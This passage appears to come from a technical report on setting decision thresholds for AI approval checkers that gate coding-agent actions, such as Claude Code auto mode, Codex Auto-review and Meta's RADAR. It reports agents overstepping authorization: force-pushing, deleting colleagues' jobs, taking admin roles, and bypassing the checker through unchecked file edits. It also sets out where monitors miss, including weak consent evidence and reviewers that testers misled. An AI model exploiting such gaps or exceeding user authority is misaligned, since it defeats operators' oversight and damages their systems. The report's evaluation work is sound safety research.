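Elkan's card-payment example gave each payment its own threshold. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler version. The bank spends a fixed amount investigating each flagged transaction and loses the full amount of any fraud it misses. The threshold is then the investigation cost divided by the transaction amount, or 1% for a €1,000 transfer if an investigation costs €10.

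The same rule makes the bank ignore small frauds. In the public card dataset that Höppner and colleagues used, a third of fraudulent payments were for less than €1.10. If an investigation costs €10, the threshold for such a payment is above 1, so the bank should let it through even if it is certain to be fraudulent. This is sensible if the payment is the only loss. If thieves use small payments to test stolen cards, the bank should count the later losses too. Similarly, if an agent's early steps lead to damaging ones, the later damage should count when setting the threshold for the early steps.

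Höppner and colleagues then asked whether models should also learn from the amounts. They trained two kinds of model, each with and without costs, and applied the same per-transaction threshold to all of them. Training with costs saved more money on both datasets. On 31,763 transactions from a large bank, it saved an extra €0.62 per transaction with logistic regression and €3.25 with boosted decision trees.

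A broader comparison by several of the same researchers gives less support to cost-based training. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, used nine public datasets, including two on fraud and three on credit. They measured savings as the share of cost that a model removes compared with the cheaper of flagging everything and flagging nothing. These are their average results for neural networks:

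| Training | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold set for each case | Set for each case, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores costs | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Weights examples by cost | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Minimizes expected cost directly | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Training without costs and then setting a separate threshold for each case saved the most, 0.41, and boosted trees reached the same figure. Both saved 0.35 with a single threshold based on average costs. Only logistic regression, the least flexible model, gained from including costs in training once the threshold was right, which fits the theory of Finocchiaro and colleagues.

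The 0.13 in the second row results from an operator counting the same cost twice. Weighted training has already shifted the scores, and the low threshold then shifts the decision again. With the $2 false alarm and $2,000 miss, the correct threshold is about one in 1,000. An action with a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous gets a weighted score of 0.09. The system flags it because 0.09 is above 0.001, although the action's true probability is only a tenth of the correct threshold. The effective threshold is therefore one in a million. Recalibrating the scores removes most of the error.

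This mistake is easy to make with a detector bought from a vendor. The vendor may have trained it on weighted examples to make it cautious. If the operator then applies a consequence-weighted threshold to the raw scores, the operator will flag far too much. Checking the scores against observed frequencies would reveal the problem.

### Costs in a reviewer's prompt

Operators rarely retrain the language models they use as approval checkers, so the obvious way to make one more careful is to tell it how bad a mistake would be. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this on AI-written code. For each of 360 problems in software repositories, they chose two proposed fixes (patches), one that had passed a set of automated tests and one that had failed. They collected 15,792 responses on these 720 patches from four reviewers: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3,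 Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool.

In the main comparison, each reviewer estimated the probability that the patch would fail and decided whether to accept or reject it. One prompt stated that both errors were equally harmful, so the reviewer should reject a patch once its probability of failing reached 50%. The other stated that accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which lowers the threshold to about 9%. The prompts were otherwise identical.

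The new penalty moved the stated probabilities by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although it contains no information about the patch and should have changed only the decision. Some of this was random variation, since a reviewer can give different answers to the same prompt. In a smaller set of cases, changing the penalty moved the probabilities by 9 to 17 points, while repeating the same prompt moved them by 5 to 15. The difference was clear for three reviewers but not for DeepSeek.

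In a controlled set of cases, the heavier penalty lowered the average risk estimates from DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 by 7 to 10 points and left Grok's average unchanged. The direction of the change matters more than its size, because a reviewer that lowers its estimate as the penalty rises can keep approving patches without breaking the stated rule.

Kudum and colleagues measured harm as a loss of 10 for each bad patch accepted and 1 for each good patch rejected. Rejecting everything gives a loss of 1 per problem. For the second and third columns below, code applied the 9% threshold to probabilities from the two prompts.

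| Reviewer | Its own decisions, 10:1 prompt | Code rule, probabilities from the 10:1 prompt | Code rule, probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Every reviewer's own decisions were worse than rejecting every patch. The reviewers mostly applied the threshold correctly, and for three of them, 88% to 98% of decisions agreed with the stated probabilities. The errors were largely in the probabilities. When the prompt gave equal costs, GPT-5.5 put the risk below the 9% threshold for only 1.5% of patches. When the prompt gave the 10:1 penalty, its loss of 3.53 implies that it did so for at least a quarter of the patches that failed. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the four reviewers when asked only for a probability,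 so choosing the most capable reviewer would not have prevented the problem.

Mistral sometimes seemed to copy the threshold from the prompt. When a second model had indicated that the patch was fine, Mistral reported the exact threshold as its probability in 37 of the 80 cases where the prompt contained the threshold, and in none of the matching cases where it didn't. It rejected the patch in all 37 cases, as the instructions required for a tie. The experiment can't show whether Mistral copied the threshold or made its decision first and then stated a number that fit.

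Kudum and colleagues changed the penalty and the printed threshold together, so it is unclear which one changed the probabilities. An operator who states the costs but leaves out the threshold might get a different result. In the last column, the equal-cost probabilities reduced the loss for all four reviewers, mainly because the code then rejected nearly every patch. It accepted at most 2.25% of patches, and none of the four reviewers did better than rejecting them all.

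### Other tests of stated stakes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) let models answer a question or decline, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a correct one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much across that range. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

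Applying the rule in code, outside the model, helped all ten models on a very hard set of questions. For GPT-5-mini, the average score at high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always declining scores 0. None of the ten models reached 0, so declining every question would still have scored higher. The models were too sure of their wrong answers for the rule to correct. Several of the ten are also small or inexpensive models, which may follow instructions less well than larger ones.

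In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) isolated the final step. The prompt gave the model a threshold and the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so the model only had to choose between giving the answer and declining. Twelve versions of four small open models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means switching from declining to answering exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it.

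Changing the prompt's wording had a much larger effect than changing the number in it. When Moon kept the stated threshold at 0.75 and added one line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Operators may therefore change nothing by putting a more precise number in the prompt. An instruction such as Anthropic's "err on the side of blocking" can make a checker much more cautious, but the operator has to measure how much.

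Larger models follow stated thresholds somewhat better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, declined more questions as the threshold rose, but that a one-point rise in its confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Moon also trained a small model on examples with four different thresholds in the prompt. The trained model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its choices still disagreed too often with the rule it had learned from.

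Stakes can affect a judge even when nobody asks it to weigh them. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three models to label 1,520 responses safe or unsafe, and added a sentence on what the scores would mean for the model that wrote them. When told that high scores would lead to that model's release to millions of users, DeepSeek-R1 labeled 23% of the borderline harmful responses unsafe, compared with 33% when the prompt did not mention consequences. If anything, the prospect of release should have made it stricter, because an unsafe model would reach more people. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

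Across all judges and conditions, 58 of 72 comparisons showed more leniency or no change. Counting the "no change" cases makes the effect look more consistent than it was. The sentence was also about what would happen to the judged model, whereas a threshold depends on the damage from a miss. Still, the result is a good reason to keep unnecessary talk of consequences out of a safety judge's prompt.

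### Leaving the costs to code

Kudum and colleagues also built a system that separates estimating the risk from making the decision. The reviewer sees the patch and estimates only its probability of failing, without being told about costs or a decision. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gives its own failure score. A formula fitted on separate problems combines the two into one probability, and code applies the threshold. When both errors carried the same penalty, the system accepted 58% to 68% of patches, depending on the reviewer, and its loss was 0.69 to 0.85 per problem. With the 10:1 penalty, it accepted no patches.

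The second result depends heavily on the test set, although it looks like a failure of the method. The set was built so that half the patches fail, which means the system should accept a patch only when the evidence favors success by more than 10 to 1. The second model's evidence was much weaker. When Kudum and colleagues reduced its score to a simple verdict, the verdict was favorable for 65% of good patches and 45% of bad ones, so a favorable verdict favored success by only 1.4 to 1.

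Suppose instead that 10% of patches fail, as might happen on a team of careful programmers. The odds of success are then 9 to 1 before the second model reviews the patch, so evidence of just over 1.1 to 1 is enough to accept it. A favorable verdict from that model would meet this threshold. Scores that are useless in the experiment could therefore be useful in practice, provided the operator corrects them for the new base rate.

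Code was also better than the reviewers at updating probabilities in light of new evidence. In a separate test, Kudum and colleagues gave each reviewer a warning or an all-clear and said it was 55%, 80% or 95% reliable. They compared the reviewer's revised probability with one calculated in code by applying Bayes' rule to the reviewer's original estimate. The calculated probabilities were more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of reviewer and reliability.

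How well a threshold in code works depends on the quality of the score it receives. Moon took the probability each model gave that its answer was right, recalibrated it on one set of trivia questions, and applied a threshold to it on another. At a threshold of 0.75, this did worse than just telling the models they could abstain.

A checker's prompt can leave out the penalty for a miss and the threshold, but it needs to include relevant facts about the action. For example, whether a database is live or a test copy affects both the damage from deleting it and the chance that the user wanted it deleted. Including such facts means the prompt can't hide the stakes completely, because a model that reads "production database" can infer that they are high. The experiments above varied stated penalties and consequences, so they don't show how much these facts distort a model's estimate.

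An operator can test a checker for this fault in an afternoon by running the same actions through it several times with the same prompt, then several times with only the costs changed, and comparing how far the probabilities move in each case. Kudum and colleagues recommend this comparison for any system that uses a model's probabilities, and note that a single prompt could pass if the model gives its probability before it receives the costs. The test would also suit a checker that gives several judgments in one response, such as OpenAI's, which rates an action's risk and its authorization together.

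## How do deployed coding agents weigh consequences, and what do their makers report?

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer coding agents in which a second model approves or blocks risky actions, and Meta uses a risk score to decide which code changes need a human reviewer. All three are stricter with some actions because of the damage those actions could do. They do this mainly by sorting actions into categories. None of them documents a numerical threshold that falls as the possible damage grows.

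### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with an approval checker. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic lets the agent read files, search code and make plans without going through the checker, because these actions can't change anything. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, where version control lets the user review the edits afterwards. But if the agent writes a script there and then tries to run it, the checker examines what the script does.

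Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes outside the project folder go to the checker. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because it would let the commands that can do the most damage skip the check.

The checker's instructions contain more than 20 block rules. Some cover acts that are irreversible or reach outside systems, such as mass-deleting cloud storage or sending internal data to an outside service. Others cover turning off logs, running code from an unknown repository, and deploying to production. If a rule matches, the checker looks for an exception, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and then for evidence that the user asked for the action.

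By August 2026 Anthropic had added hard denials, which no request from the user can override. Someone who wants to send secrets to an outside destination has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Actions in auto mode therefore take one of four routes:

| Route | Typical actions |
|---|---|
| Run without a check | Reading, searching, editing files in the project |
| Run unless the checker objects | Ordinary shell commands and web requests |
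| Run only with clear consent | Overwriting shared history, mass deletion, production deployment |
| Never run in auto mode | Sending code or secrets outside |

Anthropic has also improved the checker, without moving its threshold, by giving it more facts about the system it protects. When a command could discard unsaved work in a repository, the checker's input now includes the repository's status, which shows what the command would erase. When the agent is about to push code to a server, the input includes whether the destination is public or private. As the database trials showed, a checker needs facts like these to judge how much damage a command would do.

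By design, the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Originally, it also didn't see the results that tools returned. Hiding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the checker to make a bad decision, and hiding the results keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. But when an agent cancels "job abc123", the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. When Anthropic tested a fuller transcript, the checker did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent exceeds what the user authorized. With the commands alone, the checker missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

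### Categories instead of a numerical threshold

The four routes depend on severity, but they do not apply the threshold rule from decision theory, which needs a probability and an estimate of the damage. Anthropic does not describe its checker as producing either.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly recognized a dangerous deletion or a force-push (a command that overwrites the history on a shared server) but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the checker let the agent force-push.

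A consequence-weighted rule would require clearer consent for overwriting shared history than for correcting a comment. Anthropic tried to get this result by rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is consistent with the experiments that told models the stakes, in which models did not reliably adjust their decisions when the stakes changed.

The checker sometimes compares what the user authorized with how much an action would affect. Anthropic reports that in one internal case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The checker blocked it. In another case, it stopped an agent from killing processes across about two thousand containers and deleting training jobs that occupied hundreds of processors. These cases show what the checker can catch, but they are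 successes the company selected, so they don't show how often it catches such actions.

### When the cautious first stage alone would pay

The figures Anthropic published in March 2026 are enough to calculate how much damage a miss would have to do to justify a stricter setting. The cautious first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. The whole pipeline, which includes the reasoning second stage, had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%.

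Assume that one action in 10,000 is dangerous, so a million actions include 100 dangerous ones. If the operator blocked everything that the first stage flagged, the system would catch 93.4 of them on average, compared with 83 for the whole pipeline. It would also raise about 85,000 false alarms instead of 4,000. The extra 10.4 catches therefore cost about 81,000 extra false alarms, and the stricter setting pays only if

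**C_M / C_FA ≥ 80,992 / 10.4 ≈ 7,800**

At $2 per false alarm, a miss would have to cost at least $15,600. The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed base rate:

| Base rate among checked actions | Extra catches per million | Extra false alarms per million | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,040 | 80,190 | 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 104 | 80,919 | 778 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.4 | 80,992 | 7,800 |
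| 1 in 100,000 | 1.04 | 80,999 | 78,000 |

The base rate should be higher among checked actions than among all actions, because reading files and editing the project skip the check. Anthropic does not publish either figure.

By the same method, at a base rate of one in 10,000, having no checker is cheapest if a miss costs less than about 48 times as much as a false alarm. The whole pipeline is cheapest from there to 7,800 times, the first stage alone up to about 139,000 times, and blocking everything beyond that. If a false alarm costs $2, the cutoffs are miss costs of about $96, $15,600 and $277,000.

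The middle line is the least certain because it depends on only about five of the 52 dangerous actions, the ones that the first stage caught and the second stage released. (The published 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) A 95% interval for their share of the 52 runs from about 5% to 22%, which puts the break-even ratio anywhere from roughly 4,000 to 17,000. On Anthropic's thousand synthetic attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose by less, from 1.8% to 5.7%, which gives a higher ratio of about 21,000.

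A false alarm in auto mode may also cost much less than $2. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so Anthropic says a false alarm results in a single retry. A person has to step in only after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. With the first stage alone, false alarms would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with 5,000 for the whole pipeline.

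Suppose a retry costs 10 cents and an interruption costs $2. If one in every 20 false alarms leads to an interruption, that adds an average of 10 cents per false alarm. Each false alarm then costs 20 cents, and the break-even damage falls to about $1,560. It would be somewhat higher if false alarms came three in a row. Many mistakes on a shared system cost more than $1,560, but most overeager actions may cost far less, and Anthropic has not published what its misses cost.

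An operator can make a different choice for different kinds of action. Take the earlier example of production-database deletions, where one proposal in twenty is a mistake. If the checker's error rates were the same there, using the first stage alone would be the better choice once a miss was 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. The operator could send the first stage's flags for those deletions straight to a person and keep the second stage for everything else. This would be a consequence-weighted threshold. Anthropic already has the parts to build it, but does not describe using them this way.

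Anthropic also cites a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the checker is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could account for the 10%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include at least one false alarm if each session had about 26 checked actions.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

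The same article contains the most relevant published comparison of outcomes, because it grades harm by severity. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm an action did, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for it.

On the harm scale, 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Harmful actions rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

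These percentages describe flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use. Counting only flagged sessions can also make one mode look more harmful than the other when both are equally harmful. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions nor the share flagged in each mode, so readers can't check whether this happened or calculate a margin of error.

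Users chose their own mode, which probably affected the results. Auto mode was still optional in those months, and Anthropic had warned in March that it was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done their production work with manual approval. Level 7 damage is much easier to do in production, so manual sessions could look worse even if people reviewed each command well.

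Other biases could hide part of auto mode's advantage. Its sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one. Grading errors could also hide some of the advantage. If the model wrongly marked 2% of the sessions in each group as seriously harmful, those errors would account for most of the 2.4% but only about a third of the 6.3%.

The comparison is therefore moderate evidence that auto mode does no worse than the approvals people give in practice. The company's separate study with 1,053 paid testers also supports this, since the checker blocked far more planted dangerous commands than people did. But an operator can't use either result to choose between a stricter and a looser checker, because both compare a single setting with human approval.

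### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the current project but not use the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox also makes the folder with the project's version history read-only. An agent that deleted every file in the project could destroy work not yet recorded in that history, but not the history itself.

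When Codex needs to do something the sandbox forbids, it asks for approval. With Auto-review switched on, the request goes to a separate agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this agent sees the conversation and the relevant tool calls with their results, and can occasionally run read-only commands to look things up. It has more information for judging damage than Claude Code's original checker, but it also reads more text that an attacker could have written.

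The reviewer gives each action a risk level and judges how clearly the user authorized it. OpenAI documents these rules:

| Risk level | What the action needs |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Policy must allow it |
| High | Enough user authorization, and no rule that forbids it |
| Critical | Nothing is enough; the reviewer denies it |

If the review fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run. Organizations can replace part of the policy with their own text. Inside the company, OpenAI (2026) adds fixed rules around the reviewer. For example, agents may view code proposals without approval, and they can't reach the text-sharing site Pastebin at all.

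Of the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI document, this is the closest to a consequence-weighted threshold. The policy allows less doubt about the user's wishes as an action's potential harm increases, and allows none at the critical level. But it uses categories rather than numbers. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's description of the reviewer's output, lists four risk levels from low to critical and four authorization levels from unknown to high, but no probability or estimate of loss. The documentation doesn't define "enough" authorization as a number either.

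The reviewer originally used a single numerical threshold for every action. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, which introduced the reviewer to Codex's public code in March 2026, allowed automatic approval only for actions with a risk score below 80. That score combined severity with consent. The early instructions told the reviewer to score clear destruction at 80 or above, but to give an action a lower score if the user had explicitly requested it. A score of 70 could therefore mean a minor action that the user hadn't requested or a very damaging one that they had. Recording severity and consent separately allows a policy to require more consent for actions that could do more damage.

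Without a numeric threshold, the wording of the policy determines the operating point, and rewording it can move that point a long way. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI released new instructions for the reviewer on July 9, 2026, and that the reviewer then flagged ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the earlier policy four days later. The release note that Vaughan quotes confirms that OpenAI rolled back a "prompting regression" but not what the reviewer had been flagging. Running a fixed set of routine actions through the reviewer before each release would detect a shift of that size.

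### What OpenAI's figures measure

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The agents carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

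The sandbox makes the reviewer's job easier by concentrating the risk in fewer actions. If one of the 10,000 actions is dangerous and needs to leave the sandbox, the base rate among reviewed actions is one in 720. A reviewer that checked all 10,000 and wrongly denied 0.9% of the harmless ones would raise 90 false alarms, compared with at most seven here. But actions that stay inside the sandbox aren't reviewed, so this arrangement works only as long as the sandbox keeps any harm they do small.

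Trębacz and colleagues report these results for a reviewer that runs GPT-5.4 with little reasoning:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal requests to leave the sandbox that it approved | 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions that it denied | 90.3% |
| Synthetic attacks to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data that it denied | 99.3% |
| The same kind of attacks, with deletion and data tampering included | 90.2% |
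| Harmful runs in a hard monitoring benchmark with at least one denial | 96.1% |

The approval rate mostly shows how much the reviewer interferes with work, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the 0.9% that the reviewer did not approve are disagreements with a user. Some may be false alarms, and others may be dangerous actions that the user should not have approved.

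The companies' figures aren't comparable enough to show which checker is better. OpenAI's 90.3% corresponds to a miss rate of 9.7%, lower than the 17% for Claude Code, but OpenAI used synthetic cases while Anthropic's came from real sessions. The two companies also decided separately what counted as overeager. On Anthropic's own synthetic data leaks, its pipeline missed 5.7%.

The drop in recall from 99.3% to 90.2% is more informative about how the reviewer treats severity. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the additional misses because they were not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If so, the reviewer was letting minor harm through, as a consequence-weighted threshold should. Recall still falls because it counts every miss equally. A figure weighted by damage would be more useful to an operator and would show whether any of the allowed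 deletions were severe.

OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a security guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and a model that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look routine. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the current turn so the agent can't keep trying variations.

### Meta's thresholds for code changes

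Meta publishes numbers for its thresholds. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without waiting for a human reviewer. A machine-learning model gives each change a Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely the change is to cause a bad outcome, mainly a failure in Meta's live services. RADAR converts the score to a percentile, so a threshold of P5 lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk, and P50 lets through the lowest half.

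| Source of the change | Default threshold |
|---|---|
| A person | P5 |
| Bots without an established safety record | P20 |
| Automated tasks on an approved list | P50 |

A change that passes the threshold faces further checks. A language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that the code is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any sign of a bug or security problem sends the change to a person. Automated tasks can make only a limited number of changes per day. Approved bot changes take effect after a set waiting period, during which someone can still reject them.

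Meta's default threshold is ten times as permissive for approved bots as for people. These bots do narrow jobs, such as deleting unused code, and each task must have caused no incident in the previous 60 days, so the looser threshold reflects a lower expected base rate of incidents. If the Diff Risk Score already takes the source of a change into account, Meta counts that record twice. A clean record is also weak evidence when a task has made few changes. Adams and colleagues require a minimum number of changes but don't state it.

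None of these thresholds depends on how much damage a change could do. The score estimates probability, so a change that might briefly break an internal page could get the same score as one that might take down a major service. RADAR accounts for damage through fixed exclusions instead. It never approves changes to open-source code or to code covered by the financial-reporting rules of the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act, whatever their scores. Each organization within Meta can also set its own thresholds based on how much risk it will accept, and one has in effect switched off the score for changes by bots.

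If Meta recalculates its percentiles over current changes, a P50 threshold lets half of all changes past the score even if every change has become twice as likely to fail. This keeps the reviewers' workload steady, like the cap on flags described at the start, but the accepted risk can change.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the codebase. Reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. Much of the difference arises because RADAR selects the changes least likely to fail. In the paper's example, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the ones that cause incidents. The unflagged 90% would have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of the flagged group, even without any review.

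Adams and colleagues also relaxed the threshold from P25 to P50 and report that safety did not suffer. They conclude that a looser threshold can admit more low-risk changes without a proportional rise in incidents. That is plausible if the score ranks changes well, but their figures don't test it. RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31% after the move to P50, but the paper gives no earlier rate. The incident and reversal rates combine all 535,000 reviewed changes, so they can't show whether incidents became more common after the move. To find out, Meta could compare incidents among changes scored between P25 and P50 with those among changes scored below P25, and record how much damage each incident did.

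## What do independent tests of approval checkers show?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each evaluated their own systems. Outside researchers have since tested the Claude Code and Codex checkers on tasks with known correct answers. Some of these tasks differ only in how much is at stake, so the results also show whether a checker becomes stricter when a miss would do more damage.

### A test with higher and lower stakes

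Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The requests cover four operations tasks: deleting old branches, canceling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Their wording ranges from a direct command to a hint such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and their target ranges from one named item to everything in a range of ticket numbers. The affected system is either low-impact, such as a development queue, or high-impact, such as a production queue.

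An answer key lists the items the agent may change in each case. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and a judge model compared each one with the key.

| Actions | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, missed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81% | 20% |
| The 160 the checker saw | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70% | 32% |
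| The 93 file edits it didn't see | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

The checker blocked 30% of the dangerous actions sent to it and 32% of the safe ones, which is about as good as blocking three in ten actions at random.

The file edits happened partly because of how the simulation was set up. A file in the project folder represented the state of the cluster, and the usual commands were sometimes unavailable, so agents canceled jobs and deleted objects by editing that file. Auto mode doesn't check these edits, so no threshold on the checker would stop them. On a real cluster, editing a local file wouldn't usually cancel a job, but it can have similar effects in projects whose files control live infrastructure.

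The breakdown by risk level bears most directly on consequence-weighted thresholds:

| System | Dangerous actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Low-impact | 8 of 67 (12%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| High-impact | 19 of 75 (25%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |

The checker was stricter when the stakes were higher. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The rise in false alarms is too large to be chance, but the 95% intervals for the two miss rates overlap. On the high-impact systems, a pass had a likelihood ratio of 0.747/0.652, or about 1.15. A ratio above one means that an action was, if anything, slightly more likely to be dangerous after the checker had approved it. With a detector this uninformative, the best policy is to block or allow the whole class of actions, depending on which would do less harm.

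Two features of the test may exaggerate the rise in false alarms. When the checker blocked a command to restart several production services, the agent tried to restart them one at a time, and each refusal counted as another false alarm. Restarts account for 13 of the 22 false alarms. The figures by risk level also include the unchecked file edits, so both blocking rates would rise if the agent used more shell commands and fewer edits on high-impact systems.

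The miss rate also fell as the "blast radius" grew, from 94.4% for one named item to 77.6% for the broadest requests. But AmPermBench uses the term for how many items a request seems to cover, not how much damage an action could do. The evidence for the trend is also weak. Ji and colleagues state that the intervals for the two ends don't overlap, but the printed intervals do (83% to 100% and 66% to 89%). They also point out that the mix of tasks changes along the scale. Within job cancellation, the miss rate went from 57% to 46% and back to 58% as requests grew broader. Their explanation for the overall fall is that the checker is more likely to flag a long list of targets than a single, precisely aimed wrong deletion. That would fit a checker that judges how risky a command looks without establishing whose branch it deletes.

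Agents don't compensate by taking more care when more is at stake. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks, with no approval step. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the prompt described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. When they acted, they changed something they shouldn't have in 37.3% and 37.6% of runs, respectively. Several of the models were small, and newer ones may hold back more. But if agents overreach as often on systems where a miss could do more damage, the detector's threshold should be lower for those systems.

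### An answer key with unstated rules

Some of AmPermBench's misses are doubtful. In one case, the checker allowed a script that only printed which jobs it would cancel, and the judge counted this as a miss. In another, the judge accepted an edit to another user's job. A person who rechecked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

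The answer key has a more serious problem. In the job-cancellation tasks, a user called Alex owns two stale development jobs with ticket number 4812 in their names, one for a language project and one for a vision project. When Alex asks the agent to clean up "my" stale jobs in a range that includes 4812, the key lists canceling the language job as allowed and canceling the vision job as forbidden, although Alex mentions neither project. The broadest requests omit even the word "my", yet the key still lists touching a job that belongs to a colleague, Sam, as forbidden.

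A careful assistant would ask before canceling Sam's job, but it's much less clear that canceling Alex's own vision job is an overreach. Other benchmarks also have difficulty judging whether an action was authorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) measures how often agents exceed the authority a user gave them. It found that a person agreed with its judge model on 97% of these verdicts, but the model sometimes labeled an action as permitted when the person read the request more narrowly.

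### Three products on the same tasks

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how much these unstated rules matter. They ran AmPermBench on later versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code. A program, rather than a judge model, checked each action against the answer key and labeled it out of scope if it affected anything the key didn't permit.

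| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 46% | 37% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 31% |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from authorized ones. Claude Code had only 24 out-of-scope actions, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The block rates also can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only the actions its own agent proposed.

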